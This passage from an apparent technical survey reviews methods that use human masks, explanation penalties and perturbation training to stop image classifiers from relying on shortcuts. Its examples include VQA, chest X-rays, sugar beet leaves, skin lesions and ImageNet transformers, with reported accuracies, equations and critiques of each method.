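The human regions somewhat changed the explanations but made no difference to accuracy on VQA-CP. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as improperly supported if the region that most influenced it was not among the three most relevant. With human scores, 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's were improperly supported, which was lower than for the other versions.

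### A version that does need the right regions

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) counted a method as successful only if it passed the random-region control. Their own method adds four losses to the ordinary task loss. They tested each alone on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly. The common answers again differed between training and testing. UpDn scored 36.8% on this shifted test set.

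| Added loss | What it trains the model to do | Shifted test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Answer correctly from the relevant objects alone | 40.9% |
| Uncertainty | Give all answers equal probability when only irrelevant objects remain | 38.3% |
| Invariance | Keep the gradients on irrelevant objects near zero | 38.9% |
| Alignment | Match the gradients to the human importance scores | 41.6% |
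| All four (VisFIS) | | 43.8% |

The invariance loss is close to the 2017 gradient penalty, and the alignment loss has a similar aim to HINT. The first two losses change the input and use no explanation. The sufficiency loss alone gained 4.1 points, so much of the benefit may come from the annotations, without any constraint on the gradients.

With random importance scores, VisFIS fell to 33.3%, below plain training. The same happened on two datasets of real photographs, GQA and VQA-HAT, so unlike HINT and SCR, this method clearly uses the information in the annotations. But some harm is to be expected in this test, because with random scores the uncertainty loss trains the model to be uncertain on inputs that contain the objects it needs. A more telling comparison is with a model trained on random subsets of the objects without annotations, which scored 39.1%, 4.7 points below VisFIS with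 real scores.

It's less clear that better explanations produced that lead. The rank correlation between model and human importance (multiplied by 100) was 28.8 for plain training but only 22.7 for VisFIS, the most accurate model. Across many models, average agreement with people correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14).

Ying and colleagues then sorted 4 million predictions by how faithful their explanations were. They measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the objects that the explanation ranked highest and recording how the model's confidence changed. Among the most faithful explanations, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed fully with the human scores, and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among the least faithful, agreement with the human scores had essentially no relation to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it supports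 the view that a plausible explanation is informative only if it is also faithful.

They also asked whether tests of "right reasons", such as whether a model's answers stay the same when irrelevant objects change, can predict how it will do on shifted data. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding the "right reasons" measures lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.852.

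### When the relevant object is missing from the input

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, replied to the sceptics that the earlier tests had been unfair. UpDn receives only an object detector's output, not the photograph, and the detector makes many mistakes. If a question is about a cow and the detector has missed the cow or labelled it a horse, no ranking of the regions can be right. On GQA, the detector's output included all the objects and attributes needed to answer only about 30% of the training questions.

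Matching annotations to regions added further errors. The usual procedure marks a region as relevant if it overlaps the annotated object enough, regardless of what the detector identifies in it. An average question had 5.4 relevant regions under this rule, but only 2.6 of them also had the right content.

To correct this, Reich and Schultz replaced the detector's vectors with readable ones that encode each object's name, attributes and position. They could check what a region contained, fix wrong names and add missing objects to the training data. The test data kept the detector's mistakes, but some results cover only the questions for which nothing relevant was missing. On those questions in the shifted test set, UpDn scored 55.9% when trained on the detector's output and 62.5% when trained on the corrected data. The table shows how many points each method added to the baseline trained on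 the same data.

| Method | Detector's output | Corrected data, regions matched by overlap | Corrected data, regions matched by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +1.68 | +3.86 | +6.30 |
| Aligning attention weights | −0.67 | +1.45 | +3.63 |
| SCR | +0.21 | +1.38 | +1.80 |
| HINT | −1.09 | +0.89 | +1.63 |

All four methods do better when the relevant objects are present, including attention alignment, which had failed in the HINT experiments. The last two columns come closest to testing whether the regions matter, because the training data is the same and only the choice of relevant regions differs. Better regions add more than two points for VisFIS and attention alignment, but less than one for HINT and SCR. The reply is therefore convincing about the potential of such methods, but it doesn't show that corrected explanations caused the original eight-point gains. Correcting the data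 also raised the baseline by 6.6 points, more than any of the methods added.

The benefit did not carry over consistently to VQA-HAT, where the annotations cover only 80 kinds of object and the questions often require common sense. Reich and Schultz could not say whether the annotations or the questions were the cause.

Their second paper that year, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), argues that a test of whether a model relies on the photograph should be impossible to pass without it. The paper sorts the UpDn model's answers by whether they were correct and whether the model relied on the relevant objects. On VQA-CP, 36% of all answers were correct without relying on those objects, and only 14% were correct and relied on them. On the shifted version of GQA, two thirds of the correct answers did not rely on the relevant objects. A model's score on these tests can therefore rise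 without the model using the photograph any better, and may not rise even when it does.

### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) studied a similar question using medical images in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They started from the common assumption that when a network does badly at a new hospital, its attribution map will highlight the wrong part of the image, and that correcting the map should improve the network's performance.

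They gave the same masks to five methods, all using an 18-layer ResNet:

- **Masked** trains on images in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order, and tests on normal images.
- **ActDiff** shows the network both the normal image x and the scrambled one x′, and penalises the difference between its internal activations, ‖o(x′) − o(x)‖₂.
- **Adversarial** training also makes the two sets of activations alike, by training a second network to tell them apart and the first to prevent it.
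- **GradMask** penalises the input gradient of the difference between the two class scores, outside the mask.
- The fifth is the **2017 loss**.

Only the last two of the five methods constrain an explanation. The researchers first tried all five on artificial images containing one or two crosses and a small box, whose position indicated the right answer in training but the wrong one in testing. The network with plain training relied on the box and got every test image wrong. On these images, the networks with better-placed maps were also more accurate.

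The tests on real images used two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from a Spanish collection and 10% from an American one, and these proportions were reversed in the validation and test sets. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where differences between the sites were visible. In the second set, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back. The masks were boxes around the affected areas. Viviano and colleagues measured AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the overlap (IoU) between the mask and the strongest parts of the input-gradient map. They averaged the results over ten runs.

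| Method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 2017 loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The most accurate methods for the heart and for pneumonia both had slightly worse maps than plain training. GradMask had the best maps for pneumonia, but its AUC was no better than guessing (0.5). That AUC is still far above 0.20, so GradMask did weaken the shortcut, but the model didn't learn useful features to replace it.

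Even the improvement in GradMask's pneumonia maps depends on the kind of map. The overlap rose from 0.10 to 0.17 in maps of input gradients, which GradMask acts on, but in occlusion maps it was 0.08 both with and without GradMask. The two kinds of map agreed better for the heart images, where the overlap in occlusion maps also rose, from 0.41 to 0.50.

Viviano and colleagues repeated the heart experiment with both hospitals equally represented in each class, so there was no shortcut to remove. GradMask raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55 but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94, which shows that a model's explanations can change with little change in its behaviour.

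The weak link is limited evidence for several reasons. A difference between hospitals or camera positions may affect the whole image, including the part inside the mask, in which case no map can show that the network avoids it. The training sets were small (5,542 and 2,696 images) and the shifts were severe. Tuning may also partly explain the poor result for the 2017 loss. Viviano and colleagues tried penalty strengths only up to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1,000, though the two scales may not be directly comparable.

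### Can a map reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

People have to find a spurious feature before they can draw a mask around it, and they often use attribution maps for that too. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well this works on networks in which they had planted shortcuts. The tasks were judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

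They then confirmed that each network used the feature by adding it to images that the network did not assign to the affected class and measuring how often the answer switched to that class. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time counted as spurious, and those that switched less than 10% of the time for all three features counted as normal. The next table compares their maps for the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

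| Comparison | Gradient, bone age | Guided Backpropagation, bone age | Gradient, dogs | Guided Backpropagation, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| The two networks on images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight a visible tag when the network uses it. But the values in the second row are nearly as high, even though the normal network ignores the tag. For gradient maps of dogs they are even higher, so a person who saw the tag highlighted would learn almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. An explanation loss applied to the normal network's maps would penalise it for a shortcut it doesn't use.

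The third row represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. With Guided Backpropagation, the two networks' maps look very similar. The gradient maps differ more, but this helps little in practice because an engineer has no normal copy of the network for comparison. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

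Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for the network that relied on spurious features was 4 without explanations. With attribution maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious features, so the maps made people more doubtful but not enough to reject the network. The only group with a median of 2 had received a warning and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as stripes.

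Belsare and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, applied this kind of test to models that combine images and language. They generated grids of coloured shapes with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. In one version of the data, all the red squares are to the left of the circle, so a model can ignore position and count every red square. The other version adds red squares elsewhere, which makes that shortcut fail. They trained the same kind of model on each version. The model trained on the first version answered every question correctly on that version but only 49% on the other, and only 8% on some questions with two spatial conditions. Both models had first learned to draw boxes around the objects that a phrase mentions, but this training in grounding did not prevent the shortcut.

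An explanation method should give different results for these two models. MultiViz, a gradient-based method, placed about 44% of its attribution on the relevant objects for both. MultiSHAP, which scores interactions between words and parts of the image, placed 61.6% there for the model that reasoned correctly and 68.9% for the one that used the shortcut. MultiSHAP may still have represented the shortcut faithfully, because on grids where the shortcut works, all the red squares are relevant objects, and a faithful map would highlight them too. If so, the problem is judging a map by which objects it highlights, since two different strategies can depend on the same objects.

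Ordinary saliency maps miss some shortcuts because the shortcuts are not in the image being explained. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep. Without the square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal that the missing square was the cause.

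Their alternative traces the prediction back to the training images. It first measures how similarly a training example and the test example would change the network's weights θ, using the cosine between their loss gradients:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big).$$

It then takes the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives a map of the parts that mattered for this test image. The most influential training image showed a sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

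Bacha and George also checked such maps against the network's behaviour, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, trained the network on the result for one step, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.08 on average, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead. In the sheep example, an ordinary map of a training image might also have shown the red square, but Grad-CAM was applied only to the test image, and someone who didn't suspect the square would have no particular reason to check other images.

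## Changing the marked pixels instead of penalising them: leaves and skin lesions

A classifier that ignores the background should give the same answer when the background changes. In Viviano and colleagues' X-ray experiments, the most accurate networks came from methods that scrambled the pixels outside the mask without constraining the attribution map. Other researchers have compared this approach with explanation losses on two practical problems: detecting disease in sugar beet leaves, where networks relied on the background, and recognising skin cancer, where they relied on coloured patches.

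### Leaf discs and a person in the loop

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained networks to recognise Cercospora leaf spot, a disease of sugar beet. They cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel) and photographed them with an ordinary colour camera and a hyperspectral one, which records many more wavelengths. On the hyperspectral images, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 99%, which was suspiciously high because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network recognised healthy discs by their tissue but infected ones by the agar, even when spots were visible. The agar under infected discs did reflect light differently, so the network could use it to tell the classes apart.

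Schramowski and colleagues propose explanatory interactive learning to correct such networks. In each round, the program selects an image, predicts its class and shows the user an explanation of the prediction. If the class is wrong, the user corrects it. If the class is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant parts of the image, the user marks them. The program then retrains with the correction.

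The correction can be a gradient penalty, as in the 2017 loss, or a set of counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but different values in the marked parts. For the bird classifier f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a waterbird at (1, 1) might get the counterexample (1, −1). If both must have the same score, then w₁ + w₂ = w₁ − w₂, so w₂ is zero. Counterexamples also work for classifiers without gradients. The explanation still has to be faithful when the user looks at it, but training does not optimise it directly.

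Schramowski and colleagues compared counterexamples with the gradient penalty on pictures of clothing with a grey decoy square in one corner. Test accuracy was 48% with plain training, 82% with one counterexample per image, and 85% with three. The gradient penalty also reached 85%.

For the leaves, the penalty was applied to gradients at the last convolutional layer. A plant physiologist looked at the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason, so the researchers applied one correction to every image instead of going through many rounds with a user. The penalty lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 99% to 95%. They also tested the network with the clue removed, by replacing the background with a constant colour. Compared with plain training, the penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 87% when that colour was the background's average, and from 50% to 82% when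 it was the whole image's average. Both colours remove the information in the agar, but the plainly trained network did much worse with the second, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the colour chosen. On the ordinary colour photographs, no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely.

They also showed 106 people a simulated classifier whose accuracy rose to 100% over 30 tiny images. People trusted it less when its explanations ended up showing a wrong rule, even though its answers were right. Training that improves the maps without changing what the network uses could therefore lead people to trust the network more than they should.

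### Penalising contributions to the score

The skin-cancer problem comes from Rieger and colleagues, who used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, 2,282 of them malignant. None of the malignant lesions have the coloured patches that appear beside about half of the benign ones. Their method, CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization), replaces the input gradient with a different explanation. For a chosen group of pixels S, contextual decomposition splits the class scores g(x) into two parts:

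$$g(x) = \beta_S(x) + \gamma_S(x).$$

The first part, β, is the contribution of the pixels in S, and γ is everything else. The method makes this split at the first layer and carries both parts forward through each later layer. CDEP then converts the contributions to the scale of probabilities and adds the following explanation loss, where t is the contribution that the user wants, usually zero:

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta_S(x_i) - t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1.$$

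Unlike a gradient penalty, CDEP can penalise reliance on a decoy even where the slope is almost zero. In the earlier example, f = x₁ + 3 tanh(10x₂), the output at (1, 1) is about 4, and CDEP would penalise the 3 that x₂ contributes. Because S can be any group, CDEP can also treat a group of pixels differently from the individual pixels in it, which is how it made some progress on the coloured digits.

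Contextual decomposition needs only a forward pass, so training doesn't compute a gradient of a gradient, and engineers can freeze the early layers and train just the last few. Freezing those layers is what saves computation. When Rieger and colleagues instead trained a whole network on Decoy MNIST, CDEP took 17.1 seconds per pass over the data, compared with 11.2 for the 2017 loss and 4.7 for plain training, and it also used the most memory.

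The lesion experiment used a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its final layers trained further. A program made the masks by dividing each photograph into segments and marking those whose average colour was far from typical Caucasian skin. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 and the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.61. Ordinary training on only the images without patches, which needs no explanations, reached 0.88 and 0.59, about half the AUC gain and more than half the F1 gain.

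*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports a separate comparison in which neither penalty helped much. On lesions without patches, accuracy was 88.4% with plain training, 88.1% with the 2017 loss and 87.9% with CDEP. The 2017 loss did much worse in Rieger and colleagues' small-batch experiment.

The lesion photographs contain a second shortcut, the rulers that doctors often lay beside lesions they have diagnosed as cancer. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found some kind of measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. The networks learned to use this shortcut with or without CDEP, since the masks covered only the patches.

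### Training for the worst change to the marked pixels

Heo, Piratla and colleagues, in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, dispense with the explanation. They change the marked pixels during training and require the network to keep its answer. With m for the mask (1 on irrelevant pixels), ε for the change to each pixel, and ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel, training minimises

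$$\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the highest loss that changing each marked pixel by at most κ can produce, and α sets how much it counts. In the bird classifier, a waterbird on water is x = (1, 1). If the background is marked as irrelevant and κ = 2, x₂ can fall to −1. The lowest score is then 2 for the weights (2, 0), 0 for (1, 1) and −2 for (0, 2), so the second term is lowest for (2, 0), the weights that use only the bird.

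Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues try three substitutes. The random version adds noise to the marked pixels in several copies of the image and averages the loss over them. The adversarial version searches for the worst case in seven steps. Each step changes the marked pixels in the direction that raises the loss, then limits each pixel's total change to κ. The search may miss the worst case, so it can underestimate the maximum.

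The interval version overestimates it instead. It replaces each marked pixel with the range from κ below its value to κ above, then works out, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take. The loss uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for each of the others. If that loss is small, no allowed change can make the actual loss large. But the ranges are too wide, because the method doesn't account for how units depend on one another. For example, if t lies between −1 and 1, and one unit computes t and another −t, their sum is always zero, but the calculation gives a range from −2 to 2. These errors accumulate, and Heo and colleagues recommend the interval version only for small networks.

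### Flat at the training points but not between them

Their case against gradient penalties is that a penalty checks the slope only at the training images. Let t be a decoy that is 0 in every image of one class and 1 in every image of the other, and consider a network whose score depends on t alone:

$$h(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3,\qquad h'(t) = 6t(1-t).$$

The slope of h is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so the gradient penalty is zero on the whole training set. But h rises from 0 to 1 between those points, and the network classifies entirely by the decoy. Training with changes of up to κ = 1 would expose this, because changing t from 0 to 1 could give an image the other class's score. A small κ would not help much, because h only reaches 0.028 with κ = 0.1.

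Smoothing also limits such functions. Because h rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, it has to be steep in the middle (its slope peaks at 1.5), and a strong penalty on large weights discourages such steepness. But the same penalty also makes the network less responsive to the features it should use.

Heo and colleagues make the argument precise for Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and after seeing some data it predicts with an average of the functions that fit. Each input has a length scale, the distance over which the function can change noticeably. They give the inverse square of the length scale a prior with mean a/b, so a small a/b means very smooth functions. Theorem 1 assumes that the slope in the irrelevant input x₂ is exactly zero at every training point. Moving x₂ by δ then still changes the prediction:

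$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta a}{b}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where Θ means "in proportion to". The only way to shrink the right-hand side for a given input and change is to make a/b small, which smooths the function in the relevant input too.

The theorem is more useful as a statement about scale than as a strict bound. Reversing the sign of every training value also reverses the sign of the left-hand side, so the constant hidden in Θ can't be positive for every dataset. The proof also uses an approximation that holds only for changes much smaller than the distance to the training points.

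Theorem 2 covers training with perturbations:

$$\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big|\;\le\;2C\,\frac{a}{b}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}.$$

Here δ_max is the largest distance along x₂ from any input to a training point, and f_max is the largest value of the function. The new quantity, C, is the largest distance along x₂ from any input to one that the trained model predicts well. If the model predicts well at points every 0.2 units, C is 0.1. If it predicts well everywhere, C and the effect of the irrelevant input are both zero, even without smoothing. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a model that predicts well for every value of the irrelevant input can't depend on it much. The theorem does not show that training will reach a small C.

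An experiment with a three-layer network on two-dimensional data is consistent with both theorems. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes was vertical near the training points, as it should be, but curved elsewhere. Adding strong weight penalties straightened it, while the interval version gave a nearly vertical boundary without strong weight penalties.

### Many irrelevant pixels

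Perturbation training has a weakness of its own, which Heo and colleagues demonstrate in Proposition 1 with a linear model. There are D irrelevant features, each equal to the target y in the training data, and one relevant feature that equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. The random version adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best-fitting weights are then

$$w_{\text{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{(each)},\qquad w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{D+K}.$$

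For K = 10, the weights add up as follows.

| Irrelevant features (D) | Their total weight | Weight of the relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 90% | 10% |

This happens because independent noise cancels out. The average of D noisy copies has a variance of 1/D, so with 90 copies the model can recover y more precisely from the irrelevant features than from the relevant one. If the noise shifted all the copies by the same amount, it would not cancel, and their total weight would stay at 9% however many there were. Pixel-by-pixel noise is therefore a poor match for a background that covers half the image.

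In practice, combining the methods helped. Heo and colleagues built a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy fills half of each picture and can be on either side of the digit. Accuracy on the worst digit was 10.5% with plain training, 46.2% with the gradient penalty, 51.4% with the adversarial version, and 95.8% with the gradient penalty and adversarial version together. Gradients measured on the training images suggest why. The gradient penalty made the network insensitive to the decoy but also weakened its response to the digit. The interval version, which improved accuracy about as much on its own, kept a strong response to the digit but left some sensitivity to the decoy.

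### Results on leaves and lesions

The next table shows worst-group accuracy as a percentage, averaged over three runs. For the leaves, the groups are the two classes, and the test images have a constant background. For the lesions, the groups are cancerous, benign with a patch and benign without a patch.

| Method | Leaves | Lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| 2017 loss | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
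| CDEP | 54.2 ± 24.7 | 60.9 ± 3.0 |
| Random changes | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 55.2 ± 6.6 |
| Adversarial changes | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
| Interval bounds | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
| Adversarial changes + 2017 loss | 76.7 ± 2.8 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
| Interval bounds + 2017 loss | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 1.8 |

On the leaves, the adversarial version beat the gradient penalty by ten points, and the best combination added another 1.6. The advantage partly depends on the test background. With mild noise instead of a constant colour, the gradient penalty scored 66.1% and its combination with adversarial changes scored 67.2%. With the strongest noise, the two methods scored 34.8% and 50.8%, compared with 22.0% for plain training.

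The lesion results are less impressive than they look. Cancerous images never have patches, so the fair comparison is with benign images without patches.

| Method | Benign, no patch | Cancerous | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| 2017 loss | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Adversarial changes | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Adversarial changes + 2017 loss | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

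All three methods recognised more benign lesions but missed more cancers. This can happen when a network requires more evidence to classify a lesion as cancer, even if it still uses the same features. Accuracy averaged over the two groups rose by at most 2.2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

Heo and colleagues also painted over the patches on benign lesions with an average colour. Accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the adversarial version and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the interval version, with large differences between runs. Both kinds of network had learned to tolerate changes of up to κ in each of the patch's pixels, but they evidently still depended on the patch being there.

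Heo and colleagues suggest several reasons why CDEP did worse here than in its own paper. Rieger and colleagues had trained the last layers of a large pretrained network and measured AUC and F1. Heo and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, so that all the methods had the same starting point, and measured worst-group accuracy. Their decoys were also much larger than the squares in the original Decoy MNIST, where every method does well. On the lesions, CDEP matched the 2017 loss. Its average on the leaves is not very informative because the standard deviation was 24.7 points.

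The extra accuracy requires more computing time. On the lesions, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as plain training. Interval bounds took 2.2 times as long, adversarial changes 4.9 times and the adversarial combination 7.0 times.

### Bounding the gradient across a region

Interval arithmetic can also make the explanation itself more reliable. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, calculate how much an input gradient can vary when the input moves within a box T. They call an explanation δ-input-robust if, for every input feature i,

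$$\Big|\max_{x\in T}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_i}-\min_{x\in T}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_i}\Big|\le\delta_i,$$

where 𝓛 is the loss or any other output that the user wants explained. To find the two extremes, they pass ranges of values forward through the network and then backward through the gradient calculation.

For example, suppose the score comes from a single unit, 3·ReLU(2t − 1), with the decoy at t = 0. The unit is off there, so the gradient is zero. If t can vary between −1 and 1, the input to the ReLU ranges from −3 to 1, so the unit may be on or off and the gradient lies between the bounds 0 and 6. The bounds therefore show that the score can depend on t, even though the gradient at t = 0 is zero.

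The calculation takes about as much computation as four forward passes. Its ranges can be wider than the true ones but never narrower, so a small computed range guarantees that the true range is small. It applies to networks made of linear or convolutional layers with activation functions that never decrease. Because the bounds are differentiable, Wicker and colleagues can add them to the training loss. If the gradient hardly varies across a box, it describes the network almost exactly there, so the explanation is faithful for changes within the box. The constraint can also make the network too simple. On a two-dimensional test problem with curved classes, a large enough box made the classifier's boundary a straight line. The constraint doesn't favour any particular features, so a network could be certified even if its explanation rests entirely on the agar.

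Ghitu and colleagues combine the idea with a mask in a method called R4. It penalises the largest gradient on the marked pixels anywhere in the box, instead of the gradient at the training image:

$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_xf_\theta(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2.$$

If this maximum is at most δ\*, then by the mean value theorem a change of size ε or less to the marked pixels moves the output by at most δ\*ε. (Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser bound.) In the example of h(t), the penalty would act on the steep part between the training points if the box is wide enough to include it. R4 has random, adversarial and certified versions, the last of which uses Wicker and colleagues' bounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

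| Method | Leaves | Lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.5 ± 10.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 |
| 2017 loss | 64.8 ± 20.6 | 63.0 ± 4.1 |
| Interval bounds + 2017 loss | 76.0 ± 5.1 | 70.9 ± 2.1 |
| R4, random | 66.5 ± 29.2 | 78.2 ± 4.5 |
| R4, adversarial | 79.2 ± 5.7 | 66.7 ± 1.9 |
| R4, certified | 82.3 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 9.2 |

On the leaves, the methods ranked as the theory predicts, and the one with the tightest control over the gradient did best. On the lesions, the random version did best, although it gives the weakest guarantee, and the certified version only matched the older combination. Something other than the size of the worst gradient must therefore matter on the lesions.

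R4 also works on text. In one test, every positive film review in the training set began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contained one of the two words, chosen at random. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with plain training, 64.7% with the 2017 loss and 83.0% with adversarial R4.

Ghitu and colleagues corrupted the masks in several ways to see which errors matter. On the digits, the certified version kept its accuracy with most of the masks missing. Masks that were too small did little harm, but oversized masks did the most because they suppress part of the object. The researchers advise practitioners to prioritise the accuracy of masks over their number. They also warn that a network may rely more on one shortcut when training suppresses another, which could well happen with lesion images that contain both patches and rulers.

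### Changing the input compared with constraining the map

Dembinsky and colleagues compared the two approaches on their pictures of clothing. Training on extra copies with everything but the clothing blanked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for losses on attribution maps. Both figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose each penalty strength by its accuracy on the shifted test images.

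They also tested the networks on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone. The extra copies made the networks rely more on the clothing when the shortcut was a coloured patch or a strongly correlated background. The copies helped less when the shortcut was a tint over the whole picture, because the tint also covers the clothing. Teaching the networks to be uncertain when the clothing was missing rarely helped, so changing the input is not enough by itself.

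In one experiment with coloured patches, Dembinsky and colleagues combined both kinds of training. Accuracy on shifted images rose, the network relied more on the clothing and less on the patch, and the maps moved onto the clothing. But when they altered pixels in the order the maps ranked them, the maps predicted the network's behaviour less well than before. They think the training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted what the network relied on.

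## Masks built from concepts that a language model proposes: ImageNet classifiers

GALS needed only one prompt for all of Waterbirds, because every picture shows a bird. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, from lemons to snowploughs, and no single phrase describes what matters in all of them. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses a language model to list visible concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A second model marks where these concepts appear in the training images, and the marked regions become the masks. The researchers then tune an existing classifier so that its attribution maps fit the masks.

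They argue that the outline of a whole object is too coarse a guide, because a robust classifier should recognise a bird by its distinctive parts. They take most of their experimental design from an earlier method that used whole-object outlines, so the two methods can be compared to check how much the concepts add.

### RobustViT and its whole-object masks

*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) presents the earlier method, RobustViT, which works on vision transformers already trained on ImageNet. These networks cut a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches and represent each patch as a vector. In every layer, attention weights determine how much information each patch receives from the others, and then a small network called an MLP processes each vector separately. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information from the patches,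 and the network classifies the image from that vector alone.

To get an attribution map, Chefer and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, set negative products to zero and average over the layer's parallel sets of attention weights. With Ā for the result in one layer, they combine the layers by starting from the identity matrix and repeating

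$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R.$$

The row of R that belongs to the class token is the map. The training loss is

$$0.8\,\big(2L_{\text{bg}} + 0.3L_{\text{fg}}\big) + 0.2\,L_{\text{cls}},$$

where L_bg penalises relevance outside the object and L_fg penalises relevance below 1 inside it. The weight on L_fg is small so that the network can still concentrate on particular parts of the object. L_cls raises the network's confidence in whichever class it already predicts.

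Tuning used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. The outlines came from people or from TokenCut, a program that finds the main object without labels. Chefer and colleagues tested seven transformers on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard ImageNet classifiers get wrong, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints. With TokenCut's outlines, average accuracy rose by 6.1 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and fell by 0.5 on ordinary ImageNet. Human outlines gave no better results (+5.8, +5.0 and −0.8).

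The tuned network did worse on some classes, especially those that depend on context. Pool tables were among the worst affected on ImageNet-A, because the network tended to classify the image as an object in front of the table.

### From a list of concepts to a mask

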